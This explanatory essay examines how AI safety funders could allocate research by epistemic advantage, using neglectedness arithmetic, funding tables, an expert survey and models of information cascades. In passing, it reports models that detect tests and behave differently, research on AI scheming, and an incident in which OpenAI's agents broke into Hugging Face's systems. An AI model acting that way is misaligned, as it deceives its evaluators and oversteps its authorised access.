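# Allocating AI safety research by what each institution knows best

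## What does it mean to allocate research by epistemic advantage?

Foundations, governments, universities and AI companies all fund AI safety research, and each has to decide which lines of work to back. One proposal is that an institution should lean towards the areas whose value it can judge better than others can. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend and a staff who know formal mathematics well. It could fund a popular empirical area, where researchers run experiments on existing models and most informed funders already give, or a thinly funded theoretical area, where researchers try to prove things about how AI systems learn and behave. The staff can tell a promising line of proof from a hopeless one, but they can judge empirical proposals only about as well as anyone else. People disagree about how much weight that difference should get against the other considerations.

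### AI safety research and its main areas

AI safety research tries to make AI systems trustworthy, where most other AI research tries to make them more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, divides the technical work by stage: assessing risks, building safe systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. Someone choosing between grants needs a finer division, by problem:

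- Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, for instance whether its internal activity reveals deception.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and tends to do, dangerous things included.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are better at the task than their supervisors.
- Theory tries to derive safety properties from first principles, using learning theory, game theory and related mathematics.
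- Multi-agent safety deals with failures that arise when many AI agents act together.
- Security covers defences against tampering, theft of a model and hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

Good work is hard to recognise in several of these areas. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what a successful result would look like, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. Evaluators have found that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. With so few settled outcomes to learn from, some institutions may well judge an area better than others do, but an institution can easily think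 it is one of them when it isn't.

### What counts as an epistemic advantage

An epistemic advantage is an institution's ability to judge the value of research in an area more accurately than other institutions can. For example, the foundation and five other funders might each rank the same thirty theory proposals today. If somebody works out in 2036 which proposals mattered, and the foundation's ranking is the most accurate, then the foundation had an epistemic advantage in theory research.

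An execution advantage, unlike an epistemic one, is the ability to carry out research better or more cheaply, for example through computing power or access to models. *GiveWell for AI safety* observes that the computing needs of empirical work favour for-profit hosts. But a company with a large cluster can run an experiment cheaply without knowing whether it is worth running.

Comparative advantage depends on ratios. Suppose an AI lab, picking ten projects in each area, would choose eight good ones in the empirical area and six in theory, while the foundation would choose four and five. The lab is the better judge of both areas, so the foundation has no epistemic advantage in either. The foundation still has a comparative advantage in theory, where it would choose five-sixths as many good projects as the lab, compared with half as many in the empirical area.

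Holding an unusual opinion is not in itself an epistemic advantage. A foundation that rates theory far more highly than its peers do may be wrong, and one that agrees with them about the area as a whole may still be better at judging individual projects within it. Differences in values can also look like differences in insight. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out that someone who cares about something several times more than the average person should expect to find correspondingly better opportunities there, by their own standards. This follows from their values, and they need not know anything that others don't.

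Some grants suit a particular donor for reasons unrelated to the donor's judgement. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and Good Ventures is its largest funding partner. Coefficient Giving reports in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Much of its explanation concerns who the donor is. A European policy group benefits from European money, and many grantees want no single funder to supply most of their budget. Those are good reasons for a division of labour, but outside donors need no special insight to act on them.

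### Where an advantage could come from

An institution's epistemic advantage may come from unpublished data. A company sees how its unreleased models behave, and a grantmaker may know a researcher well. Economists use the term private signal for evidence like this, which one institution has about an area's value and others do not. For example, the funding platform Manifund practises regranting, in which it gives chosen individuals a budget and lets each decide which projects to fund. In late 2023, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, four of these people gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland's team for a new line of interpretability research. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that no application form would show. Hoogland later helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that does theory-led research on alignment (getting an AI system's behaviour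 and goals to match what people intend). Manifund's review picked this grant as a success, so it shows how a private signal can guide funding but is weak evidence of how often that works.

Specialised staff are another source of epistemic advantage. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) bases its case on its founders' record of turning vague ideas into precise definitions and usable mechanisms in cryptography and other fields. They hope to do the same for AI safety. The record in cryptography is real, but it is an open question whether the skill carries over to a field where researchers have not yet agreed on what to define.

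An institution might also have a tested method of judgement. Resolution's founders argue that combining theory with experiment gives them two different filters for false progress, since an idea has to survive both. This method is plausible, but to count as tested it would need a record showing that projects which passed both filters did better than projects which passed only one.

Lastly, an institution may lack an incentive that biases others. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that labs have reason to prefer safety measures that improve their finances, and may overestimate how well they can reduce the risks of their own products. An outside funder doesn't have that incentive, though ARM Fund raises money for independent research and so has an interest in the argument. A funder without this bias can still judge proofs poorly if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

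### Marginal value and crowdedness

Even a perfect judge of theoretical research has to ask how much good another dollar would do in that area. An area's marginal value is the expected good done by the next dollar or researcher, as opposed to the average one. It depends heavily on crowdedness, meaning how much money and labour the area already has, because each addition tends to do less good than the last.

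The usual tool for estimating marginal value is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky devised it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. In that form, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out, importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel:

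good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Thinly funded areas score well because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget. This reasoning depends on an assumption about how quickly returns fall. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives an argument that returns are roughly logarithmic. The argument applies to a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to how much good their solutions do. If each order of magnitude contains about the same number of problems, each successive batch costs ten times as much to solve as the last and yields about the same benefit. Every doubling of total spending therefore does roughly the same amount of good, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to what the field has already spent.

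Other curves are possible. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. The table applies both curves to areas that differ only in funding, with the $10 million area set at 1.

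| Money already in the area | Next dollar, logarithmic returns | Next dollar, gentler curve | Whole $10m grant, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $20m | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| $40m | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| $80m | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| $160m | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

If the theoretical area has $10 million and the empirical area has $160 million, the foundation's grant does about eleven times as much good in the theoretical area under logarithmic returns, and about two and a half times as much on the gentler curve. The empirical area would have to be better by more than that factor at equal funding to be the better choice. This calculation does not yet include any institution's advantage in judgement.

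The top row is also the least reliable. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule can break down near the beginning and end of a field, and a thinly funded area may well be near its beginning. Even in the middle, the rule is approximate. In his model of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last and all worked on in parallel, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the 2 expected under the rule. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

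Defining the area is a more awkward difficulty. 80,000 Hours cautions that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, so a motivated person can change the score by redrawing the boundary. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. If the foundation counts theory-led alignment research as one area, that grant is enough to move it from the top row of the table to the bottom. The UK AISI, a government institute for AI security, has also assembled £27 million with its partners for many kinds of alignment research. The foundation's case now depends on finding a sub-area that such money has not reached.

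The foundation should also ask why the sub-area is empty. 80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the area for bad reasons, and informed funders may have looked at the proposals and found them hopeless. The foundation's knowledge of mathematics is useful for judging this. 80,000 Hours regards solvability, its name for tractability, as typically the hardest of the three factors to score, and in research the score usually depends on expert opinion. An institution with an epistemic advantage is likely to score more accurately, but none of the framework's three main factors records the scorer's likely accuracy. The framework does include a bonus for personal fit, which measures how well suited someone is to doing the work.

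### Correlated research and the portfolio

Research projects are correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017), an early account of this in AI safety, divides research by whether it assumes that future AI systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who make this assumption favour experiments on current systems. Without it, researchers have more reason to work from first principles or look for alternative designs.

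Two projects with a 30 per cent chance of success each give a 51 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, provided they are independent. If both depend entirely on the same assumption, the chance stays at 30 per cent. A project can therefore be worth including in a portfolio of projects because it could succeed in circumstances where the others fail. Krakovna used this argument to defend the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The argument applies only to reasonable assumptions, and someone still has to judge which assumptions are reasonable.

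Resolution's founders apply the same reasoning to the present. They think most safety work inside the labs now rests on too few bets, most of them purely empirical. They wrote this while recruiting for an alternative, though Geoffrey Irving, who leads the organisation, had previously worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind.

### The proposal and its conditions

A consensus area is one that most informed funders and labs already rate highly and support. The hypothesis behind the proposal is that AI safety research would do more expected good if each institution gave extra weight to areas where it has an epistemic advantage, instead of adding to consensus areas. No single text seems to state the whole proposal. 80,000 Hours advises groups that coordinate to spread out and follow comparative advantage, and Krakovna makes the case for differing assumptions. *Four Perspectives on Small Donors in EA*,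 written for donors in the effective altruism movement, lists "take advantage of local knowledge" as one strategy among several. Economists supply the formal case for specialising.

The claim holds in a given case only if the advantage is real. The foundation's staff can tell whether a proof is sound and perhaps whether a theorem is feasible to prove, but mathematics alone can't tell them whether the theorem would make any AI system safer. Resolution concedes that guarantees of the kind it seeks exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It aims to prove results under assumptions about training and then to bring practice as close to those assumptions as possible. A mathematician has an edge in judging the proofs, but much less of one in judging whether this plan is likely to work.

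The area's marginal value must also not be far below that of the alternatives. Suppose good judgement makes the foundation's theory grants one and a half times as valuable as those an average funder would pick. The foundation should then fund theory only if an average theory grant is worth more than two thirds of what the foundation could achieve with the same money in the empirical area. Otherwise, it should fund empirical work, which it understands less well, or give the money to someone who understands that work better.

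An institution that sticks to what it knows best needs others to cover the rest. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had raised the returns to technical safety work, and says it was glad that a smaller independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding such work. If every funder had kept to what it knew best, even a valuable area could have gone unfunded where none of them had an advantage.

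## Who pays for AI safety research, and which areas are crowded?

A division of labour needs several sizeable funders, but most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for thirteen grantmakers as of 1 November 2026. The table combines the five smallest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
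|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 1 |
| Five others | $17m | $53m | 8 |
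| Total | $566m | $1,852m | 140 |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview advises wealthy donors, and Astralis pools money from more than a dozen of them for work in Europe and Asia. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Part-time recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advise Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, on where to give. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, runs a similar process for a wider group of donors.

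On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of the 2025 total, and Coefficient, Longview and SFF together supplied 89 per cent. The true shares are probably a little lower, because Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis or for one of the small funds. The field looks much less concentrated when measured by number of grants instead of dollars. Among the five funders with both a dollar total and a grant count for 2025, Coefficient made 45 per cent of the grants but gave 89 per cent of the money.

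Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is only 54 per cent, even though its giving is expected to more than double. However, the 2026 figures are much less certain. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since withdrawn, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. That programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks and effects on young people as well as model safety, so only part of it will pay for safety research.

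Coefficient's growth is better documented. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). The total for 2026 should pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

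Separate funds can share the same donors. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and both he and Tallinn are backing Lightcone Commons. Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. For a proposal about epistemic advantage, who chooses the grants matters more than who funds them. At least three sets of evaluators now decide where Moskovitz's money goes, so the field has more variety than a list of donors would suggest.

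### What the Trace database covers

Manifund also runs Trace, a database that by November 2026 tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Manifund builds it mostly from funders' grant lists and US tax filings. Trace covers many more small donors than the bulletin does, but it has large gaps. The UK AISI is the only government body among its listed sources, and it omits the labs' spending on their own safety teams.

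Manifund guesses the totals for funders that don't publish them. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million over its lifetime, but can itemise only 9 per cent of that. Coefficient's public list, one of Trace's main sources, omits the $160 million Resolution grant and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling models that may be untrustworthy. Trace also collects announcements by recipients, which may include some of the missing grants. An AI system assigns most of the cause-area labels, which Manifund warns may be wrong, so Trace is better evidence of who gave money than of what it was for.

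### Governments and the labs' own teams

Manifund gives no total for government funding. One programme it describes is AI Forge, in which the US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation pay universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. Awards in its second cycle are worth about $1.5 million each over one year. The UK AISI's £27 million pool for alignment research is only partly public money, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies contributed.

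The labs probably employ more people to make models behave well than anyone else does. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full time on what it calls iterative alignment, or adjusting a model after its initial training until its outputs are acceptable. Most of them work on the labs' post-training teams. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is a guess, the labs would be spending nearly as much on this work as all the philanthropies in the table combined gave in 2025.

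How much of that counts as safety research is debatable. A chatbot that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't, so the labs would do much of this work even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Arb Research qualifies its figure with "in some sense". It also lists the approach's assumptions, including that language models don't seem very dangerous and that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice. If these assumptions are wrong, much of the work of 500 people could fail at once.

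The review is broad, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, mainly papers and blog posts. They left out security, misuse, policy and general capability tests. They also admit that they mostly capture work on problems researchers already know how to write papers about, so early or unusual lines of research may be more crowded than the review suggests.

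### What experts ranked highest

To find out where more work would help, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025, giving 546 assessments, or about five per area.

Respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

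| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
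| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it full marks. If one had given it 4, its score would have been 19.8 and it would have come third. The general pattern is somewhat firmer. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern better tests of dangerous capabilities. Work on interactions between several AI agents also scored well, and practical work scored higher than theory. The wording partly explains even this pattern, since a theory may be valuable without producing anything measurable within two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions count against slow work.

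The choice of respondents is harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues mainly approached people who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only the areas in which they had expertise. These specialists have the best evidence about an area, but they also have the most to gain from its funding. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both statements. The field may be full of good opportunities, but specialists rating their own areas might well have given high scores even if it were not.

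For a funder, the tractability question is still more useful than a head count because it concerns the effect of additional money. But the answers apply to the field in early 2025. Since then, Coefficient's annual commitments have roughly tripled, so another $10 million may no longer have the effect respondents expected.

### Crowded by one measure, thin by another

Interpretability already attracts plenty of attention. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a surge of trainees into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge misguided and blames the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, AI Forge and the company Mercor all sought proposals on interpretability. Yet respondents to the expert survey rated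 eight areas, including this kind of deep understanding, as highly important but thought $10 million could not advance them much. O'Brien and colleagues infer that these areas need larger programmes over more years. But interpretability may simply be very hard, and more money might not overcome the obstacles. Google DeepMind has already cut back some of its mechanistic work.

The rest of those eight areas are mostly security engineering, such as controlling who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and checking the supply chain for its hardware and software. The *Shallow Review* lists nobody doing this work because it excludes security. Computer security as a whole is an enormous field, but a funder would need to know how many of its practitioners work on the particular problems of AI companies, and neither Arb Research's review nor the survey gives that number.

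In theoretical AI safety research, funders have committed money before the researchers have been hired. Besides the Resolution grant, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Both organisations are new and have to recruit. By contrast, corrigibility research, a small neighbouring field that studies how to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, has too little money for the people who want to work in it. The Corrigibility Research Fund had more than 100 applicants for its first round and gave $132,000 to eight of them.

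Multi-agent safety looks more crowded by number of funders than by amount of funding. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation joined in a single call for proposals in 2026. Together they offered up to $10 million, about one per cent of what Coefficient expects to give this year.

The number of people working in an area helps estimate the value of adding one more, but it can mislead. Suppose 500 people work on iterative alignment and 20 on a theoretical problem of equal importance and tractability. With logarithmic returns, one more person does 25 times as much good on the theoretical problem. But if only 50 of the 500 are working on dangers that ordinary product development would leave unsolved, the factor is 2.5. These estimates depend mostly on the assumption that the two areas are otherwise equal, which a head count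 cannot test. Even 20 people may be too many if nobody knows how to approach a problem, and a problem on which everything else depends could need more than 500. The value of another researcher also depends on the team's resources and the person's skills. A tenth researcher may add little to a team that has computing power for nine, while a newcomer with an unfamiliar method may add more than the previous ten.

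### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The field's funding could soon change a great deal. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). It covers giving to every cause, but 5 per cent of it would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

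Anthropic had gone public by 26 November 2026, when Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, published a list of unsettled questions for grantmakers. One of Berger's two conditions therefore holds. A listing makes it easier for employees and early investors to turn their holdings into gifts, but the size of the gifts will depend on the share price when they sell.

A fall in AI share prices would hit several donors at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in one company, and employees of the labs hold shares in their employers. Chen (2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. An organisation with four donors normally expects to survive the loss of one, but if all four hold AI shares, a crash could cost it most of its income within a year. Chen asked a handful of informed people how likely the leading labs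 were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

Another of Chen's respondents thought the exposure might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. This is plausible if a crash is caused by a real slowdown in the technology, since the most urgent work would become less urgent as funding fell. But share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps advancing, and the field would then lose funding while needing it as much as ever.

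Stan raises a different worry, about independence. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such investigators depend on money from AI fortunes, outside scrutiny of the labs rises and falls with the labs' own valuations. Some funders have taken precautions. When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it and Good Ventures by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no stake in firms their policy grants could affect. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Neither rule protects the field if the shares its other donors own lose value.

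### A small and similar group of grantmakers

The 140 staff in Manifund's table include people in operations, communications and donor relations. At Coefficient, 43 people work on AI-focused grant teams, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million per person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient regards staff time as the main limit on its work, and extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied.

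One commenter, who has evaluated grants for SFF, found this puzzling. SFF's temporary hires direct millions of dollars within a month or two to organisations that seem good and need money. The commenter argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and SFF should stop. The post's author replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient increasingly identifies missing organisations and finds people to found them, which takes far more time per dollar. The author added that an organisation with a funding gap may fall below Coefficient's bar or may want money from another funder. The distinction is reasonable, but it better explains a shortage of people who can create organisations than a shortage of people who can renew grants to proven ones.

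The author also said that generalist posts often suit recent graduates and gave four successful hires as examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Four people are a tiny sample, but public profiles from 2025 also suggest that funders hire from a narrow range of backgrounds. Hardly any AI safety grantmakers at the five largest institutional funders appear to have made grants at a conventional foundation, and most appear to have come up through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It is unclear how much they lack as a result. Conventional foundations have long used written criteria and scoring, but often in areas where results are easy to measure, such as housing or health insurance. Coefficient's AI grantmakers can learn from a decade of their own grants and from private information about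 how the recipients fared.

Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, argues that people across the whole field are too alike. Researchers and funders cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where they often share offices, friends and homes. They publish much of their work on their community's own forum and often bypass peer review. Critics of research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, compare it with research on ape language fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into the apes' behavior. The danger for funders is that 140 people with the same teachers and friends will make the same mistakes, and that funders will take their agreement as confirmation.

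The field's defenders reply that a close-knit community saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it far easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. The community is also less closed than it was. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and computer science departments that once dismissed the subject now have plenty of students who want to study it.

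Personal ties give grantmakers good information about the people they know and little about anyone else. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a public funding database, similarly describes established funders as best suited to large grants, repeat recipients and opportunities already in their networks. The founders' first funding round drew 581 applications, which mostly reflects how many people the usual channels leave looking for money. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the projects, and the $1 million available paid for 33.

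## Why do well-informed institutions back the same research?

When most funders back the same area, a newcomer may reasonably take their agreement as evidence that the area is valuable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree. If ten funders each studied the area and reached the same view, the newcomer learns a lot from their agreement. If two studied it and eight followed them, the newcomer learns little more than the two knew. The eight may still have acted sensibly, which makes this kind of agreement hard to recognise.

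### Information cascades

Rational people can make the same mistake by copying one another, as Banerjee (*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992) independently showed. An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which later choosers rationally copy earlier ones and ignore their own private information.

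Suppose eleven funders choose in turn between research areas A and B. A is better, but at first every funder thinks the two are equally likely to be better. Each funder has an independent private signal, perhaps its staff's reading of some proposals, that points to the better area 70 per cent of the time. Each funder sees what earlier funders chose but not why, and tosses a coin when indifferent.

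The first funder follows its own signal, so the second can infer what that signal was. The second funder makes the same choice if its own signal agrees. If the signals conflict, they cancel out and the second funder tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two funders both chose B, and the third funder's signal points to A. The third funder knows that the first saw a B signal and that the second probably did too, though it may have seen an A signal and tossed a coin. Two B choices happen 59.5 per cent of the time when B is better and 19.5 per cent of the time when A is. A signal for A comes 30 per cent of the time when B is better and 70 per cent when A is. Multiplying gives 0.179 for B and 0.137 for A, so B still has a 57 per cent chance of being better. The third funder therefore picks B against its own evidence. It would also have picked B with a B signal, so the fourth funder learns nothing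 from its choice. The fourth funder and everyone after it are therefore in the same position as the third.

| First two choices | Probability | What the third funder does |
|---|---|---|
| Both A (better) | 59.5% | Copies |
| Both B (worse) | 19.5% | Copies |
| One of each | 21.0% | Follows its own signal |

When the first two choices differ, the signals behind them cancel, and the third funder is in the same position as the first. The odds are the same for each new pair of funders, so the share of cascades that settle on the worse area is 19.5 divided by 79, or about 25 per cent. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten funders is 0.04 per cent.

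If the eleven funders took a majority vote on all their signals, they would choose the wrong area only when six or more signals pointed to B, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. When they see only each other's choices, they are about three times as likely to end up in the wrong area, even though they hold the same evidence. In a wrong cascade that starts with the first two funders, on average, nearly seven of the eleven funders have a signal favouring the area that none of them funds.

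An outsider who mistakes a cascade for independent agreement can badly overestimate the odds that the funders are right. Eleven independent signals that all pointed the same way would put those odds at about 11,000 to 1, but in a cascade they are about 3 to 1, however many funders join.

Small differences in skill can make the group's choices worse. If the first funder's signal were right 71 per cent of the time, all ten others would defer to it at once, and the group would be wrong 29 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call someone whom others defer to in this way a fashion leader. They note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

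A funder that follows its own signal helps later funders. If indifferent funders always did this instead of tossing coins, the share of wrong cascades would fall from 25 to under 16 per cent, and those funders would be no more likely to choose wrongly themselves. Mild overconfidence can therefore help the group. Once a cascade has started, though, a funder of ordinary accuracy that breaks away is more likely to be wrong than one that copies, and the benefit goes to the funders that choose after it.

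Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose ten funders have chosen B and someone publishes a result that favours A and is as reliable as one funder's private signal. Confidence in B falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and the next funder follows its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated cascades with signals that were right 75 per cent of the time. The thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time without public information, and 98 per cent of the time with an average of ten public signals along the way.

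### Reputational herding

People who spend other people's money have another reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers may ignore what they know and mimic other managers to protect their reputations. In their model, two managers invest in turn without knowing how able they are, and observers judge each one's ability from the choices and the outcome. Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that able managers see parts of the same truth, whereas the others see unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

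For example, suppose half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and two skilled managers always see the same signal. An unskilled manager's signal is no better than a coin toss. If observers assume that both managers followed their signals, they will judge the second manager as follows.

| Second manager's result | Chance that the second manager is skilled |
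|---|---|
| Right, with the first manager | 65% |
| Right, alone | 53% |
| Wrong, with the first manager | 46% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% |

A manager who fails alongside another loses little reputation, because the evidence may have misled two skilled people. If the two disagree, at least one is unskilled. When the second manager's signal conflicts with the first manager's choice, each area is equally likely to be better, and observers will on average put the chance that a dissenting second manager is skilled at 33 per cent. Copying is safer, because even observers who realise that the second manager always copies will keep their original estimate of 50 per cent.

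Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required skilled managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. With independent signals, the second manager is indifferent about copying the first only in a special case, such as when both outcomes seemed equally likely at the start. If one outcome already seemed more likely and the first manager backs it, the second does best to back it too, since it is more likely to prove right. This can lead to bad decisions when the stakes are much higher for one outcome than the other. A grantmaker who wants a record of correct calls may reject a project that would probably fail but would do enormous good if it worked.

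### How well grantmaking fits the models

AI safety funders choose partly in sequence. Their early grants are often visible through announcements and public databases, but they seldom publish their full reasons. Results are slow, so the public evidence that would break a mistaken cascade may take years to arrive. If observers never learn which area was better, they can judge the second manager in the example only by whether that manager agreed with the first. They would put the chance that the second manager is skilled at 60 per cent after agreement and 33 per cent after disagreement.

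Rejections are less visible than grants, but people may infer them. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper, and reasonably leans towards rejecting it too. Their 2021 survey cites evidence that transplant patients refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. A funder may likewise lean against a research proposal that has gone unfunded for years. A research area might therefore be empty because many funders each judged it unpromising, or because the first two did and the rest followed them.

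Sharing an adviser can improve or worsen funders' decisions. An adviser who passes on the reasons behind earlier grants lets later funders combine the underlying evidence, as in the majority vote. But if all eleven funders rely on one adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, even if none of them copies another. One of the four regrants to Jesse Hoogland's team came from his mentor. The other three are further evidence for the project only to the extent that those regrantors had reasons of their own.

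Grantmaking also differs from the simple cascade model because funders can vary the size of a grant. A hesitant funder can give $200,000 where a confident one would give $2 million. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't form if actions always respond at least slightly to private signals, because later choosers can then keep learning from earlier ones. In Banerjee's model, cascades can still form even though people choose from a continuous range, because a near miss earns nothing and people do better by copying an earlier choice exactly. Research might resemble Banerjee's model if only one narrow line of work could succeed.

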